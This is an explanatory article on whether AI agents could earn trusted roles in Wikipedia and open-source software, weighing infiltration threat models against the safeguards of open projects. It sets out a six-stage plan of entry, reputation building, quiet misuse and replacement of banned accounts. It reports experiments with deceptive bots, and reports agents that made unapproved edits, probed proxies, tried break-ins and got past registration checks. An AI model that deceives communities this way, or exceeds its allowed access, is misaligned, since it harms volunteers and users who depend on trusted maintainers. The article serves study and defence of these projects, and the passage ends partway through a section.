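# How AI-run accounts could gain trusted roles in open collaborative projects

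## How open projects turn strangers into trusted members

An open collaborative project is a public work, such as an encyclopedia or a software library, that strangers may contribute to and volunteers govern. The best known is English Wikipedia, with more than seven million articles and about 55 million registered accounts. The other large category is open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and offer to change. Ordinary contributors can do limited harm because other people see their work and can reject it. A few people hold trusted roles, which carry powers that ordinary contributors lack. On Wikipedia, the main trusted role is administrator, who can block accounts, delete and protect pages, and grant some rights to others. In software, it is maintainer, who can accept changes into a project and often publish its releases.

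People earn trusted roles in open projects without proving their identity. They do useful work under an account name, often a pseudonym, for long enough that others come to trust the name. AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as editing pages or submitting code over many steps with little supervision, can now do much of the same work. Could AI-run accounts earn trusted roles under false pretences, use them to admit or protect more accounts, and return after each ban? The answer depends largely on what newcomers must do to get the roles and what the roles then allow them to do.

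### The ladder on English Wikipedia

A visitor can edit most Wikipedia pages without registering. According to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts, the software has given anyone who does so a temporary account since 4 November 2025. This hides their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) from casual viewers, but administrators and some other users can still look it up. Registering a permanent account takes almost no effort.

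The next two steps are automatic. According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" after ten edits and four days, and "extended confirmed" after 500 edits and 30 days. Until this year, both waiting periods started at registration. *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*, a public engineering ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, explains that some vandals registered "sleeper" accounts and left them idle until the waiting period had passed. On 5 May 2026, engineers changed the start of the four-day period to the first edit. In August, after a discussion among 74 people, English Wikipedia's editors kept the numbers for both steps and agreed that the waiting time should run from the first edit, as Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 reported in *Again and Again* (2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The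 Signpost.

After that, people have to ask for further rights. A single administrator can grant any of a dozen or so narrower rights to an editor who shows a need for them. Rollback, which reverses one editor's consecutive changes in a single step, is among the most widely held; 6,824 accounts had it in April 2024. Only 189 could edit protected templates, the blocks of shared text and code that appear on many pages. According to Wikipedia's page on requests for permissions, another of these rights, event coordinator, lets an editor create several accounts and temporarily confirm them, so that workshop participants can write articles the same day.

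Becoming a Wikipedia administrator requires a vote. The only formal requirement for candidates is an extended confirmed account, but Wikipedia's page on requests for adminship warns that those without much more experience are unlikely to succeed. WereSpielChequers (2023) found in *Thirteen years later, why are most administrators still from 2005?* that few candidates succeed with less than two years in the community. In August 2023, no administrator had started editing in 2022 or 2023.

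Candidates can become Wikipedia administrators by two routes. In a request for adminship, editors question the candidate and vote in public for seven days. A candidate generally needs between 65% and 75% support, and the outcome within that range is a matter of judgement. The other route is an election by secret ballot, which Wikipedia first tried in October 2024 and now holds about every five months. Wikipedia's page on administrator elections says that five days of discussion are followed by seven of voting, and that candidates need 70% support and at least 20 votes in favour. Three CheckUsers, volunteers with access to IP addresses, then check the ballots and strike duplicates. The first three elections produced 26 administrators from 60 candidates, but the number of candidates fell from 35 to 17 to 8.

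English Wikipedia had 815 administrators in late November 2026, down from the 1,746 that WereSpielChequers counted in August 2010, close to the peak. Those totals include inactive administrators, so the active count is a better guide to capacity. It peaked at 1,021 in February 2009, according to The Signpost (2010), and first fell below 500 in July 2019. The Signpost (2019) calculated that each active administrator then had nearly 100,000 pages to look after.

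Some of the fall in the number of administrators comes from removing inactive ones. Wikipedia's monthly list of desysoppings (removals of administrator rights) shows a very large batch in January 2023, when a new inactivity rule took effect. The deeper cause seems to be too little recruitment. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), a Wikimedia Foundation study of 284 language editions, found that administrators were leaving at a fairly steady rate while too few new ones arrived, and that their numbers were falling in almost two-thirds of the most active editions. Potential candidates often knew little about the role or found the selection process off-putting. Requests for adminship on English Wikipedia fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and have since averaged about 23 a year. Because new administrators are scarce, a capable stranger who offers to help is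 welcome.

### The ladder in open-source software

Software projects seldom set a threshold as definite as 500 edits and 30 days. A newcomer usually begins with a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. It might fix a bug or correct the documentation. If the first few go well, the maintainer starts to recognise the newcomer's name and read their work with less suspicion. The newcomer may go on to answer bug reports and then review other people's pull requests, and eventually the maintainer may decide it is simpler to let them accept changes directly. Large projects tend to write down the stages and have a group decide on promotions, while in a small project one person grants the access by changing a setting.

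Many of the most important packages are small projects. DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* is a set of interviews with five open-source security specialists. It followed the 2024 discovery that an impostor had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems that one man had been looking after. Tobie Langel, a consultant who sits on the board of the OpenJS Foundation, said that over 95% of codebases contain open-source components and that nearly all applications use the same low-level ones. Because these components are included in other software, the companies that depend on them may not know they are there, let alone who maintains them, and pay nothing for them. As a component becomes more widely used, its maintainer gets more bug reports and demands.

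Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council said that overworked maintainers have a strong incentive to bring in help, but less time to vet new people or the code they write. Fiona Krakenbürger of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pointed out that contributions normally go through review, testing and discussion. A project short of people may not do all of this.

### What each role can do, and what others can undo

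| Role | Main powers | Can others undo the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed account | Create and rename articles, upload files, edit lightly protected pages | Yes, usually with a click |
| Extended confirmed account | Edit pages on the most disputed subjects; vote on administrators | Edits, yes; election scrutineers can strike an improper vote before the count |
| Holder of a granted right | Reverse edits quickly, approve new pages or change shared templates, depending on the right | Mostly with a click |
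| Administrator | Block accounts, delete and protect pages, grant and remove most lesser rights | Yes, another administrator can reverse each act |
| Interface administrator | Change code that runs in other users' browsers | The code, yes; its effects on those users, no |
| CheckUser | See the IP addresses an account has used | No, the holder has already seen them |
| Software contributor | Propose changes | Nothing takes effect until a maintainer accepts it |
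| Software reviewer | Examine and recommend other people's changes | Yes, before or after acceptance |
| Software maintainer | Accept changes and, in many projects, appoint maintainers and publish releases | Accepted code, yes; a release already running on users' machines, no |

Administrators can reverse each other's actions, for example by restoring a deleted page or lifting a block. The software records each action in a public log, which Asikin-Garmager and colleagues used for much of their study. If an administrator went rogue, colleagues could therefore repair most of the damage soon after they noticed it. Subtle misuse is harder to detect and repair. A wrongful block that looks routine may go unreviewed, and lifting it a month later will not bring back a newcomer who has given up. Wikipedia's page on administrators forbids them to use their tools to gain an advantage in a dispute, but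 breaches are hard to identify from the log because it does not record motives.

An administrator can grant rollback but cannot appoint another administrator. Only bureaucrats, of whom there were 17 in April 2024, can do that, and only after the community has agreed. Adminship is also the route to more sensitive roles. Interface administrators must already be administrators and must protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, because malicious code on a site-wide page would run in other people's browsers. CheckUsers must have passed a request for adminship or an identical process, and then be approved by the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's elected panel for disputes.

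Editors can also take the role back. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024) described a recall procedure under which editors can require an administrator to win the community's support again. An administrator who stands in an election after a recall petition needs only 55% support.

A bad change is harder to undo in software than on Wikipedia once it has been released. Maintainers can remove it from the project's own copy of the code in minutes, but others may already have installed the release or built on it. The specialists told DFRLab that if the XZ backdoor had gone unnoticed, it would have spread to the community versions of Linux, then the commercial ones, and then machines all over the world. Withdrawing a release stops new installations, but it doesn't fix existing ones or undo whatever an intruder did in the meantime. One bad act by a maintainer can therefore do more lasting damage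 than one by a Wikipedia administrator, who generally goes through a far more public selection process.

### Conduct instead of identity

Open projects generally don't verify contributors' identities, partly because the work does not require it. An editor can check a sentence against its source, and a reviewer can read a patch, without knowing who wrote either. Anonymity also protects people who write about governments or gangs that might come after them. Identity checks also cost money and reduce goodwill. Christopher Robinson, who chaired the technical advisory council of the Open Source Security Foundation, told DFRLab that employer-style background checks are neither economically nor socially acceptable among open-source developers. Wikipedia requires CheckUsers to be adults and sign a confidentiality agreement, but it requires neither of ordinary administrators.

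Open projects rely on a record of work instead of identity, and the effort of building that record has also helped deter abuse. Honest newcomers hardly notice the effort, since they came to make edits. Someone who only wants access gets no other benefit from the work and has to repeat it after every ban. Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), which debated whether to lengthen the 30-day requirement to 90 days, contains some relevant figures. The median account that becomes extended confirmed takes about a year to get there. More than a third of the accounts that make 500 edits in their first month end up blocked, compared with about 13% of extended confirmed accounts overall. Reaching 500 edits that quickly is therefore a warning sign, though most of the accounts that do so are innocent.

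One participant in the debate welcomed the arrangement as "a pay-to-play scheme that benefits Wikipedia", since banned users who insist on returning would at least have to fix 500 things first. WhatamIdoing, the editor who had proposed the longer wait, doubted that they fix much. This editor argued that nobody running a sophisticated set of false accounts makes 500 edits by hand. They run a script, and somebody else's tool would have made the same edits anyway. Newslinger, another editor, replied that such edits are easy to spot in bulk. If both are right about scripts, as they may well be, the low thresholds never measured effort very well, and the real test came later, when voters looked for years of argument and judgement in a prospective administrator.

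That later test was hard to automate because newcomers learned slowly, by doing small jobs alongside people who knew the work. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their editing and found that the models disrupted this way of learning. New editors could produce polished text immediately but lacked the experience to tell when it broke Wikipedia's norms, and other editors rejected it. Experienced editors did better with the same tools. These editors were people using chatbots, though, and an agent that reads the policy pages itself may not make the same mistakes.

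### Bots, agents and sockpuppets

Wikipedia has long used bots, which are programs that edit by themselves, traditionally from a fixed script. The person or organisation that runs a bot is its operator. An early bot, Rambot, added data to articles on countries and cities. Others repair formatting, archive old discussions or revert vandalism. They sometimes revert well-meaning beginners by mistake, and Zhou and colleagues note that this drives some of those beginners away.

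An operator files a request for approval on a dedicated page and has to show a need for the bot. The approval covers a defined kind of edit. A bureaucrat can then add the bot flag to the account, which marks it as automated and keeps its edits out of the default list of recent changes that volunteers patrol. The flag also exempts the account from certain IP blocks and gives it the same editing access as an extended confirmed account. If the bot makes edits outside its approved task, an administrator will quickly block it. Flagged bots get less scrutiny than people because everyone knows beforehand what they are supposed to do.

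An undisclosed bot may run exactly the same script, but its operator has skipped the approval and lets others take the account for a person's. An AI agent differs from a scripted bot in what it can do, since it can pick its own tasks and answer objections on a discussion page, and its operator may declare it or hide it. (Declaring it does not settle whether its text may stay: in 2026 Wikipedia extended its rules for fast deletion to pages that a language model unmistakably wrote.)

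A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same operator secretly controls, whether a human or a program makes the contributions. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who is now a critic of the site, defines it as an unapproved alternative account belonging to someone who already has an account or has had one blocked. He adds that administrators sometimes get the accusation wrong. Wikipedia allows openly declared second accounts. An AI agent that is its operator's only account is not a sockpuppet, even if the operator hides that it is an AI.

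Bot approval is poorly suited to AI agents. An honest operator would struggle to define an agent's edits in advance, since the appeal of using an agent is not having to specify them. An operator who wants to pass an agent off as a trusted volunteer has no reason to apply, because the bot flag would reveal that the account is automated and bots may not vote in administrator elections.

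## The case that AI accounts could climb to trusted roles

Even before today's language models, people feared that a hostile group might join Wikipedia under false pretences, doing honest work first and abusing the project later. Carl Miller, who studies information warfare, told The Signpost (2019) that any organised and determined group could help large numbers of people to join the community and then use Wikipedia's own processes to change its articles and the policies behind them.

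*Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022) calls this strategy entryism and describes how it might work. A state would support people who make many constructive edits and have no visible link to each other. As they earned trust, they would seek office and join the discussions that settle which sources count as reliable, how to treat contentious subjects and how to identify sockpuppets. They would eventually be able to change Wikipedia while following its rules, and then to change the rules themselves.

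Miller and colleagues offered this as a possibility, but their data concern covert editing that needs no trusted role. They studied 86 banned accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, and found signs that someone had split similar edits among several accounts to escape notice. Miller told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the team had not attributed the edits to the Russian state. The Signpost noted that the researchers treated the evidence of coordination as only suggestive. The closest example to entryism they cited was from 2021, when the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users linked to a group in mainland China and removed administrator powers from 12 others.

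Entryism with human recruits is expensive because someone has to find them, pay them for years to do routine work such as fixing footnotes, and trust them not to quit or reveal the plan. The newer argument is that AI agents remove most of that expense.

### What swarms of agents could add

The best-known statement of this case comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older bot networks posted much the same thing from many accounts, and detection methods came to rely on that similarity, which a swarm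 would show less of.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents can infiltrate a community by mapping who talks to whom, working out what its members believe and using those beliefs to win followers. Realistic profile pictures, the right slang and irregular posting times would help them blend in. A single adversary could run thousands of these personas.

The same personas could then fake a consensus. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, more than to evidence, so many apparently independent accounts can sway them even if one operator runs them all. Schroeder called this "the illusion that 'everyone agrees,' engineered at scale" in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*. Persistence makes both problems worse. A human campaign usually winds down when the election is over or the money runs out, whereas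 agents could stay in a community for years and gradually shift its discussions, vocabulary and sense of purpose.

The examples that Schroeder and colleagues cite show AI persuasion and automated propaganda, but none is a swarm that joined a community and rose in it. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of several countries, and the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. These sites are awkward to use and few people visit them, so their main audience seems to be the crawlers that collect text for training AI systems.

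Schroeder and colleagues also report evidence against this case. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper presents this as an example of how slow and costly human operators are, a limit that AI could remove. That may be right, but making such a campaign faster and cheaper might not make it more persuasive.

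The rest is forecast. Jonas Kunst, the paper's last author, and his co-authors call their routes to harm "conditional claims", and Kunst told UBC Computer Science: "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear". The position had not changed much by October 2026. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, lists memory, adaptive planning, consistent personas and decentralised communication as components that are already emerging, but adds that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

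Schroeder and colleagues wrote about social media, where recommendation systems reward whatever gets attention, and they expect weaker effects on platforms that aren't designed to do this. Wikipedia has no such system to manipulate, but apparent agreement may matter more there because editors settle most disputes by discussion and act on the result. Ten false voices that could only nudge opinion on a social network might decide a thinly attended Wikipedia discussion.

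### The climb, stage by stage

Combining entryism with swarms gives a threat model with six stages: entry, useful routine work, social standing, a trusted role, quiet misuse, and replacement of lost accounts. At each stage, AI removes a different human limit and the project sees something different.

Joining an open project was never hard, but a human operator could keep up only so many identities before mixing them up or running out of time. With AI agents, the same operator could start hundreds, each with its own interests and habits. The project's members would see a few more newcomers than usual and nothing to connect them. An agent that failed at this point would look like any other newcomer who lost interest.

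The next stage is useful routine work, such as repairing citations, sorting bug reports and correcting documentation. Months of this are tedious for a person who only wants the access, but an agent can do it all day. Until recently, poor quality would have given the agent away in software projects. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) described the first flood of AI-written reports to open-source projects as mostly "slop", but said they improved markedly a few months into 2026. The project would now see its backlog shrinking and would find it hard to regard the work as an attack, which at this stage it isn't.

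An AI agent can use its record of accepted work to approach other projects. *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB. The agent mentioned more than six pull requests that another project had accepted, and offered to contribute to important projects. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, called this "reputation farming" and warned that agents submitting pull requests in bulk could set up later attacks. The agent openly described itself as an AI, so the episode is evidence of how fast a record can grow, but not of deception.

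Social standing takes longer to earn and used to depend on a person's fluency and ability to keep up a steady persona. A foreign operative who writes in a second language for two years is likely to make mistakes, and he has to remember what he told people about his job and where he lives. An agent writes fluently in dozens of languages. If its operator gives it a working memory, it can also keep its invented biography consistent, recall a colleague's last argument and thank the people who helped it. Other contributors would see a polite regular with sensible opinions. The agent would still have to show the judgement that human newcomers develop over those years.

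Successful Wikipedia candidates usually need two years or more to gain a trusted role, and AI can't shorten that. But it makes waiting take little effort, so an operator can have many accounts waiting at once and needs only one to succeed. If each had a 1% chance and they failed independently, a hundred accounts would give the operator about a 63% chance of at least one success. They probably wouldn't fail independently, since accounts that run on the same model share habits and the discovery of one could expose others. The project would see a capable candidate at a time when it has very few, perhaps supported by votes from the operator's other accounts.

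Misusing a trusted role unnoticed takes a different kind of patience. People with a cause tend to push it too often, which creates a pattern others can notice. An AI agent could watch thousands of pages or every incoming bug report, do honest work nearly all the time, and use its power only on the rare decision that matters to its operator. Other members would see only defensible decisions, such as a source ruled unreliable, a block that looks routine or a code change that got a light review. Voicing suspicion is also risky. An interviewee of Miller and colleagues said that Wikipedia is more likely to sanction an editor who accuses someone of being a state agent than to sanction the agent.

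When a project bans a human infiltrator, that person loses years of work and may well give up, but an operator with many agents loses one account while others are already partway to trusted roles. This is why the low cost of repeated attempts is so important to the argument. The ban would look successful to the project, but the operator's next candidate might have joined long before it, so a search for newcomers who joined just afterwards would miss it.

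### Two early experiments

Researchers had automated parts of this process before agents could attempt all of it. *WikipediaBot* (Sharevski and Jachim, 2020) described a program for vandalising Wikipedia automatically. One part registered accounts under realistic random names in about ten seconds each, although a person still had to solve the puzzle Wikipedia uses to keep out bots. Another part replaced selected words in an article with others that seemed to fit. It used a Markov chain, a table of how often each word follows the words before it in some sample text.

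For their demonstration, Sharevski and Jachim built the table from 19 articles on Chinese history and set the program to remove mentions of Uyghurs from the article about them. The program changed "repression of the Uyghurs" to "repression of the Manchus", which a reader new to the subject might not notice. It also produced "the Xinjiang War Autonomous Region", an error most people would notice.

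They ran the program only on an isolated test system and told Wikipedia's security team about it before writing the paper, so nobody knows how long such edits would have lasted on the live site. The pair feared sneaky vandalism on a large scale, with small, plausible changes coming from many accounts and getting past tools designed for human vandals. Their program covered entry and misuse but none of the steps in between. It could not have defended an edit on a discussion page, let alone stood for administrator. They suggested that a later version might also make harmless grammar corrections so that its accounts looked less like vandals, which is a very early form of the idea of doing useful routine work.

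Four years later, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) tested the conversational part in *Sleeper Social Bots*. The University of Southern California team set up a private server for Mastodon, a social network that resembles Twitter, and added bots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each bot had a description, about 100 words long, of a fictional character. In sessions in March and April 2024, participants spent 20 minutes discussing an invented California ballot measure to ban social media accounts for children under 13. Typically, five of the other users were bots and five were researchers. The researchers made only true statements in favour of the measure, while the bots opposed it with five falsehoods, including that it would lead to a national database of social media users.

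The bots adapted these falsehoods to what people wrote. When a tester argued that young children shouldn't be on social media every day, a bot called Avery replied that "social media is where I found my people", a personal detail that nobody had scripted for it. When a researcher compared the age check to showing ID at a bar, another bot answered that a bar doesn't store the data. The students didn't suspect that any users were bots, and those who tried to identify the bots afterwards were mostly wrong.

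Doshi and colleagues feared bots that would befriend people over weeks or months before trying to influence them, and thought such bots were probably online already. They argued that if two programmers with very little money could build the study's bots in six months, a government could do far more. But their experiment used only short sessions with a small sample of students, and they left tests lasting several weeks to future research. They wrote that bots are effective at changing political opinions, but did not report measuring whether anyone's opinion had changed. The bots would also talk only about the ballot measure, which regulars in any real community would soon find odd.

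Both experiments used technology that is now well out of date, so the programs' clumsiness is a poor guide to what an agent can do today. The evidence lacks long trials, which matter because passing for human among strangers for 20 minutes is much easier than doing so for two years among people who check your work.

### The argument about software

In software, the XZ Utils impostor first built up a record of hundreds of legitimate patches. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, quotes a Fastcode post that argues that language models can now generate such a record automatically. They can also supply false personas with consistent backstories who discuss technical questions, build relationships and exploit a maintainer's particular weaknesses to apply pressure. On this view, slow infiltration would no longer be rare, because an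 attacker could run campaigns against dozens of critical projects in parallel and apply what works on one maintainer to the rest.

According to Fastcode, AI has cut the preparation from three years to months or even weeks. Moody cites no case to support this, and the claim doesn't separate the time needed to write patches from the time needed to earn trust, which AI affects very differently. An agent can write a hundred patches in a day, but a maintainer who receives that many from a stranger will wonder why they are sending so many. The time might shrink in a neglected project where one exhausted maintainer decides alone and would welcome any help. The point about parallel campaigns is stronger because it doesn't depend on speed. Even if each attempt still took three years, an attacker could run fifty at once.

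Readers of the article raised good objections. Thad doubted that chatbots could keep up a long deception when they "can't maintain a consistent reality from one answer to the next", and expected the real burden on maintainers to be a glut of bad code. The improvement OpenSSF described in 2026 weakens the objection about quality, but it doesn't show whether a persona would hold up for years. An anonymous reader noted that the people behind such operations can already afford to hire human stooges, and may have been doing so for decades. If so, AI would matter less to rich states than to smaller groups that could never pay for a three-year operation. Another reader thought it would be easier to train an AI system to find existing bugs, which requires no inside access. That is a serious reason for an attacker who only wants to break into computers not to bother with infiltration.

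### What an operator might want

Whether the climb is worth the trouble depends on the operator's aim, since quite a few aims don't require a trusted role.

| Aim | What the operator would try to get | Role that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Slanted wording that lasts, and policies that favour friendly sources | None to insert the wording; administrator to protect it or block its critics |
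| Profit | Flattering articles for paying clients, or a way to steal from a program's users | New-page reviewer or administrator on Wikipedia; maintainer in software |
| Sabotage | Harmful code on other people's machines | Maintainer with the power to publish releases; interface administrator on Wikipedia |
| Shaping what AI systems learn | Text that developers will copy into their training data | Often none; administrator to keep disputed text in place |
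| Mischief | A hoax, or a burst of disruption that everyone notices | None for a hoax; administrator for mass blocks or deletions |

People already seek trusted roles for profit. Interviewees told Miller and colleagues that companies sell undisclosed Wikipedia editing, and that some paid editors had obtained administrator or patroller rights, although most lost them when others found out. Trusted accounts can also be sold. Doshi and colleagues recall that, before language models, bot developers sometimes spent months or years making accounts look authentic and then sold them to the highest bidder. An operator may therefore build up trusted accounts only to sell them, and the accounts' early behaviour would give no indication of what the buyer intends.

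Shaping what AI systems learn is unusually easy, because a false sentence only has to stay up until a developer copies the page. The Pravda network tries to do this from its own websites, where it doesn't need anybody's trust. Wikipedia would be a more valuable place for the same material, since its text already fills the information panels beside Google's search results, but an ordinary account can add a sentence there too.

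The case for seeking a trusted role is therefore strongest in software, where only a maintainer can put code directly into a release and a release is hard to recall. On Wikipedia, it is strongest for an operator who wants lasting control over how a subject is covered and expects other editors to resist.

### What would have to be true

The argument is a chain, and it fails if any one of several links is weak. The evidence has to answer these questions:

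1. Can a patient impostor reach a trusted role at all? If people have almost never managed it, cheap labour multiplies a very small number.
2. Can an agent pass as an ordinary contributor for years, including under questioning from people who know the work?
3. Does one captured role make the next easier to capture or protect? Otherwise the operator pays the full price for each, and honest colleagues can undo much of what it achieves.
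4. Do moderators find automated accounts before they gain power, and does finding one lead to the others?
5. Does a ban cost the operator enough to discourage another attempt?
6. Is a trusted role worth several years of preparation to someone who could use the same AI to hunt for existing bugs, or to make slanted edits from an ordinary account?

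## The case that safeguards will hold, and the case that overload is the greater danger

Many people who worry about AI in open projects do not think the main problem is AI-run accounts that pose as humans and slowly earn trust. Some argue that the projects' ordinary safeguards would contain such an account even if it gained a trusted role. Others argue that agents do more harm from outside, by using up volunteers' time, than they could do in trusted roles.

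### Why an impostor might not get far

The argument for resilience starts with the records that open projects keep. Wikipedia saves successive versions of each page and the name of the account that made each change, and software projects keep a similar history of their code. If members come to suspect that an account is an impostor after it has spent two years earning a role, they can review everything it did in that time and see which subjects it kept returning to and whose votes supported it.

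The same records also make damage easy to repair. AI lets an operator write a convincing false passage with less effort, but it does not make the passage harder to remove. To keep control of a busy article, an infiltrator would have to win the argument again each time another editor reopened it.

Several reviewers are also much harder to fool than one. If three people independently checked each code change, and each caught half of the harmful ones, only one harmful change in eight would get past all three. People who have worked with a colleague for years also notice when that colleague acts out of character. Some regular contributors meet in person or on video calls, which an AI-run account would have to keep avoiding.

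Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about generative AI and elections were overblown given the available evidence. In their view, persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, and producing more misleading material does not mean that more people will see or believe it. Their argument is about voters, so it applies more to propaganda in open projects than to harmful code.

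### Cheaper routes to the same powers

An attacker who wants a maintainer's powers can also steal a maintainer's login, which avoids the years of good work an infiltrator would need to earn the role. In September 2025, a single phishing email tricked Josh Junon, who maintained several popular JavaScript packages, into giving away his login. The security company Aikido reported that attackers then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together were downloaded more than two billion times a week.

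Other attacks need no trusted role. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a flaw in the public registry where Ruby programmers publish and download packages. Until the registry's maintainers fixed it in November 2026, anyone with a key for publishing packages might have been able to run code on the registry's server. The maintainers ran code this way in a test. They found no sign that anyone else had, but their records did not go back far enough to rule it out.

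AI also makes these shortcuts easier, since a language model can write phishing emails and look for flaws. This weakens the argument that slow infiltration will become common because AI can do the labour. An attacker's choice depends on how infiltration compares with the alternatives, and infiltration could become much easier and still be the slowest way in.

Those who fear infiltration can answer that an infiltrator who has earned an account can wait years for the right moment to use it, whereas a thief has to act before the owner notices and changes the password. On Wikipedia, a stolen administrator account might be enough to block users wrongly for an afternoon, but the entryism that Miller and colleagues described, in which trusted members gradually change the rules, would require accounts that last.

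They can also reply to the argument about safeguards that a public history helps only after someone has a reason to read it. Many small packages have only one maintainer, so the calculation with three reviewers does not apply to them. An impostor has to persuade one tired person instead of an electorate. The argument about safeguards is therefore strongest for closely watched Wikipedia articles and large software projects, and weakest for small packages that many other programs depend on.

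### Harm without a trusted role

The overload argument is that agents can write changes faster than people can review them. The time it took to write a change used to limit how many strangers submitted. An agent can now write one in minutes, but a reviewer still has to understand it before accepting or rejecting it. A few hundred people who each send an agent to help a project could overwhelm its reviewers, even if none of them deceives anyone or intends harm.

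Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were what he called AI slop. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

Even at the low end of those figures, a report takes one and a half hours of work, and the team of seven reads about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, which comes to 30 hours. AI had made an existing problem worse, but AI slop accounts for only about six of those hours, because Stenberg did not attribute most of the wrong reports to AI.

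Figures on pull requests are more encouraging. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted about 84% of them, compared with 91% of similar pull requests that people wrote without it. But a developer chose to submit each one, so unsupervised agents may do worse.

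Both sets of figures are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then. But the improvement in AI-written reports that OpenSSF described in 2026 could leave maintainers with more work, because a true bug report needs a fix, a test and usually a new release, while a false one can be closed and forgotten.

On Wikipedia, the equivalent burden is draft articles. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, describes a deluge of AI-written drafts that ranged from gibberish to plausible text with invented facts. The plausible drafts take longer to deal with because an editor has to look up the sources to discover they don't support the text.

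### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, published the results of a search for AI agents on its sites. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the search began after reports that rogue agents had tried to break into other websites and use them for unrelated tasks. The foundation focused on OpenAI's agents and believes they were behind the edits, attempted break-ins and heavy traffic it found.

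Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement at length. Almost all the agents' edits were tests in "sandboxes" (practice pages), and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the foundation thinks may have been malicious attempts to use the tool as a proxy for fetching data from other websites. Nobody had applied for the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

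Agents also tried and failed both to break into Etherpad, a note-taking tool the foundation hosts for the community, and to use it as another proxy. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, wrote notes there about their tasks, but this did not seem to develop into coordination.

The traffic was much larger. Agents made millions of requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search those facts. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May.

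During that outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave out data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The engineers' account is in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). Scrapers, programs that copy data in bulk, started overloading the service on Thursday 7 May. On Friday, engineers limited the heaviest users they could identify from a sample of one request in 128, but the trouble continued all weekend. On Monday they searched the service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Timeouts returned to their usual level after the engineers applied a rule against it.

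The service's own safeguards caused part of the damage. When the service was overloaded, it began refusing requests, including those from the program that keeps its data up to date. The data became stale, which triggered another safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. The Wikimedia Phabricator ticket does not name the scrapers' operators, so OpenAI's part in the outage is only a possibility.

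The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had compromised its systems or data. The practice pages kept the test edits away from readers, and the attacks on the note-taking tool failed. This fits the resilience view, but these agents did not try to earn anyone's trust, so their failure is weak evidence of how well Wikipedia would resist one that did. The edits were also in Wikimedia's public histories, yet the search that identified the agents began only after reports about other websites.

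Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, warned about overload. She said the pressure adds costs "for servers and humans" and can shut out human visitors by causing outages (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). She was also concerned about how much effort it took to investigate the activity and work out who was responsible. She argued that AI systems should at least be easy for non-profit websites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them. Automated traffic was already growing before these incidents. In 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, the foundation reported that bots had driven a 50% increase in its bandwidth use since 2024.

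### The flood of packages at RubyGems

The Ruby registry had a more serious incident in the same month. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) reconstructed it from the packages in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The first package they attribute to an OpenAI agent appeared on 5 May, and agents submitted more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. The agents did not need a reputation, since anyone can open an account and publish a package, and they got around the email check meant to slow mass registration.

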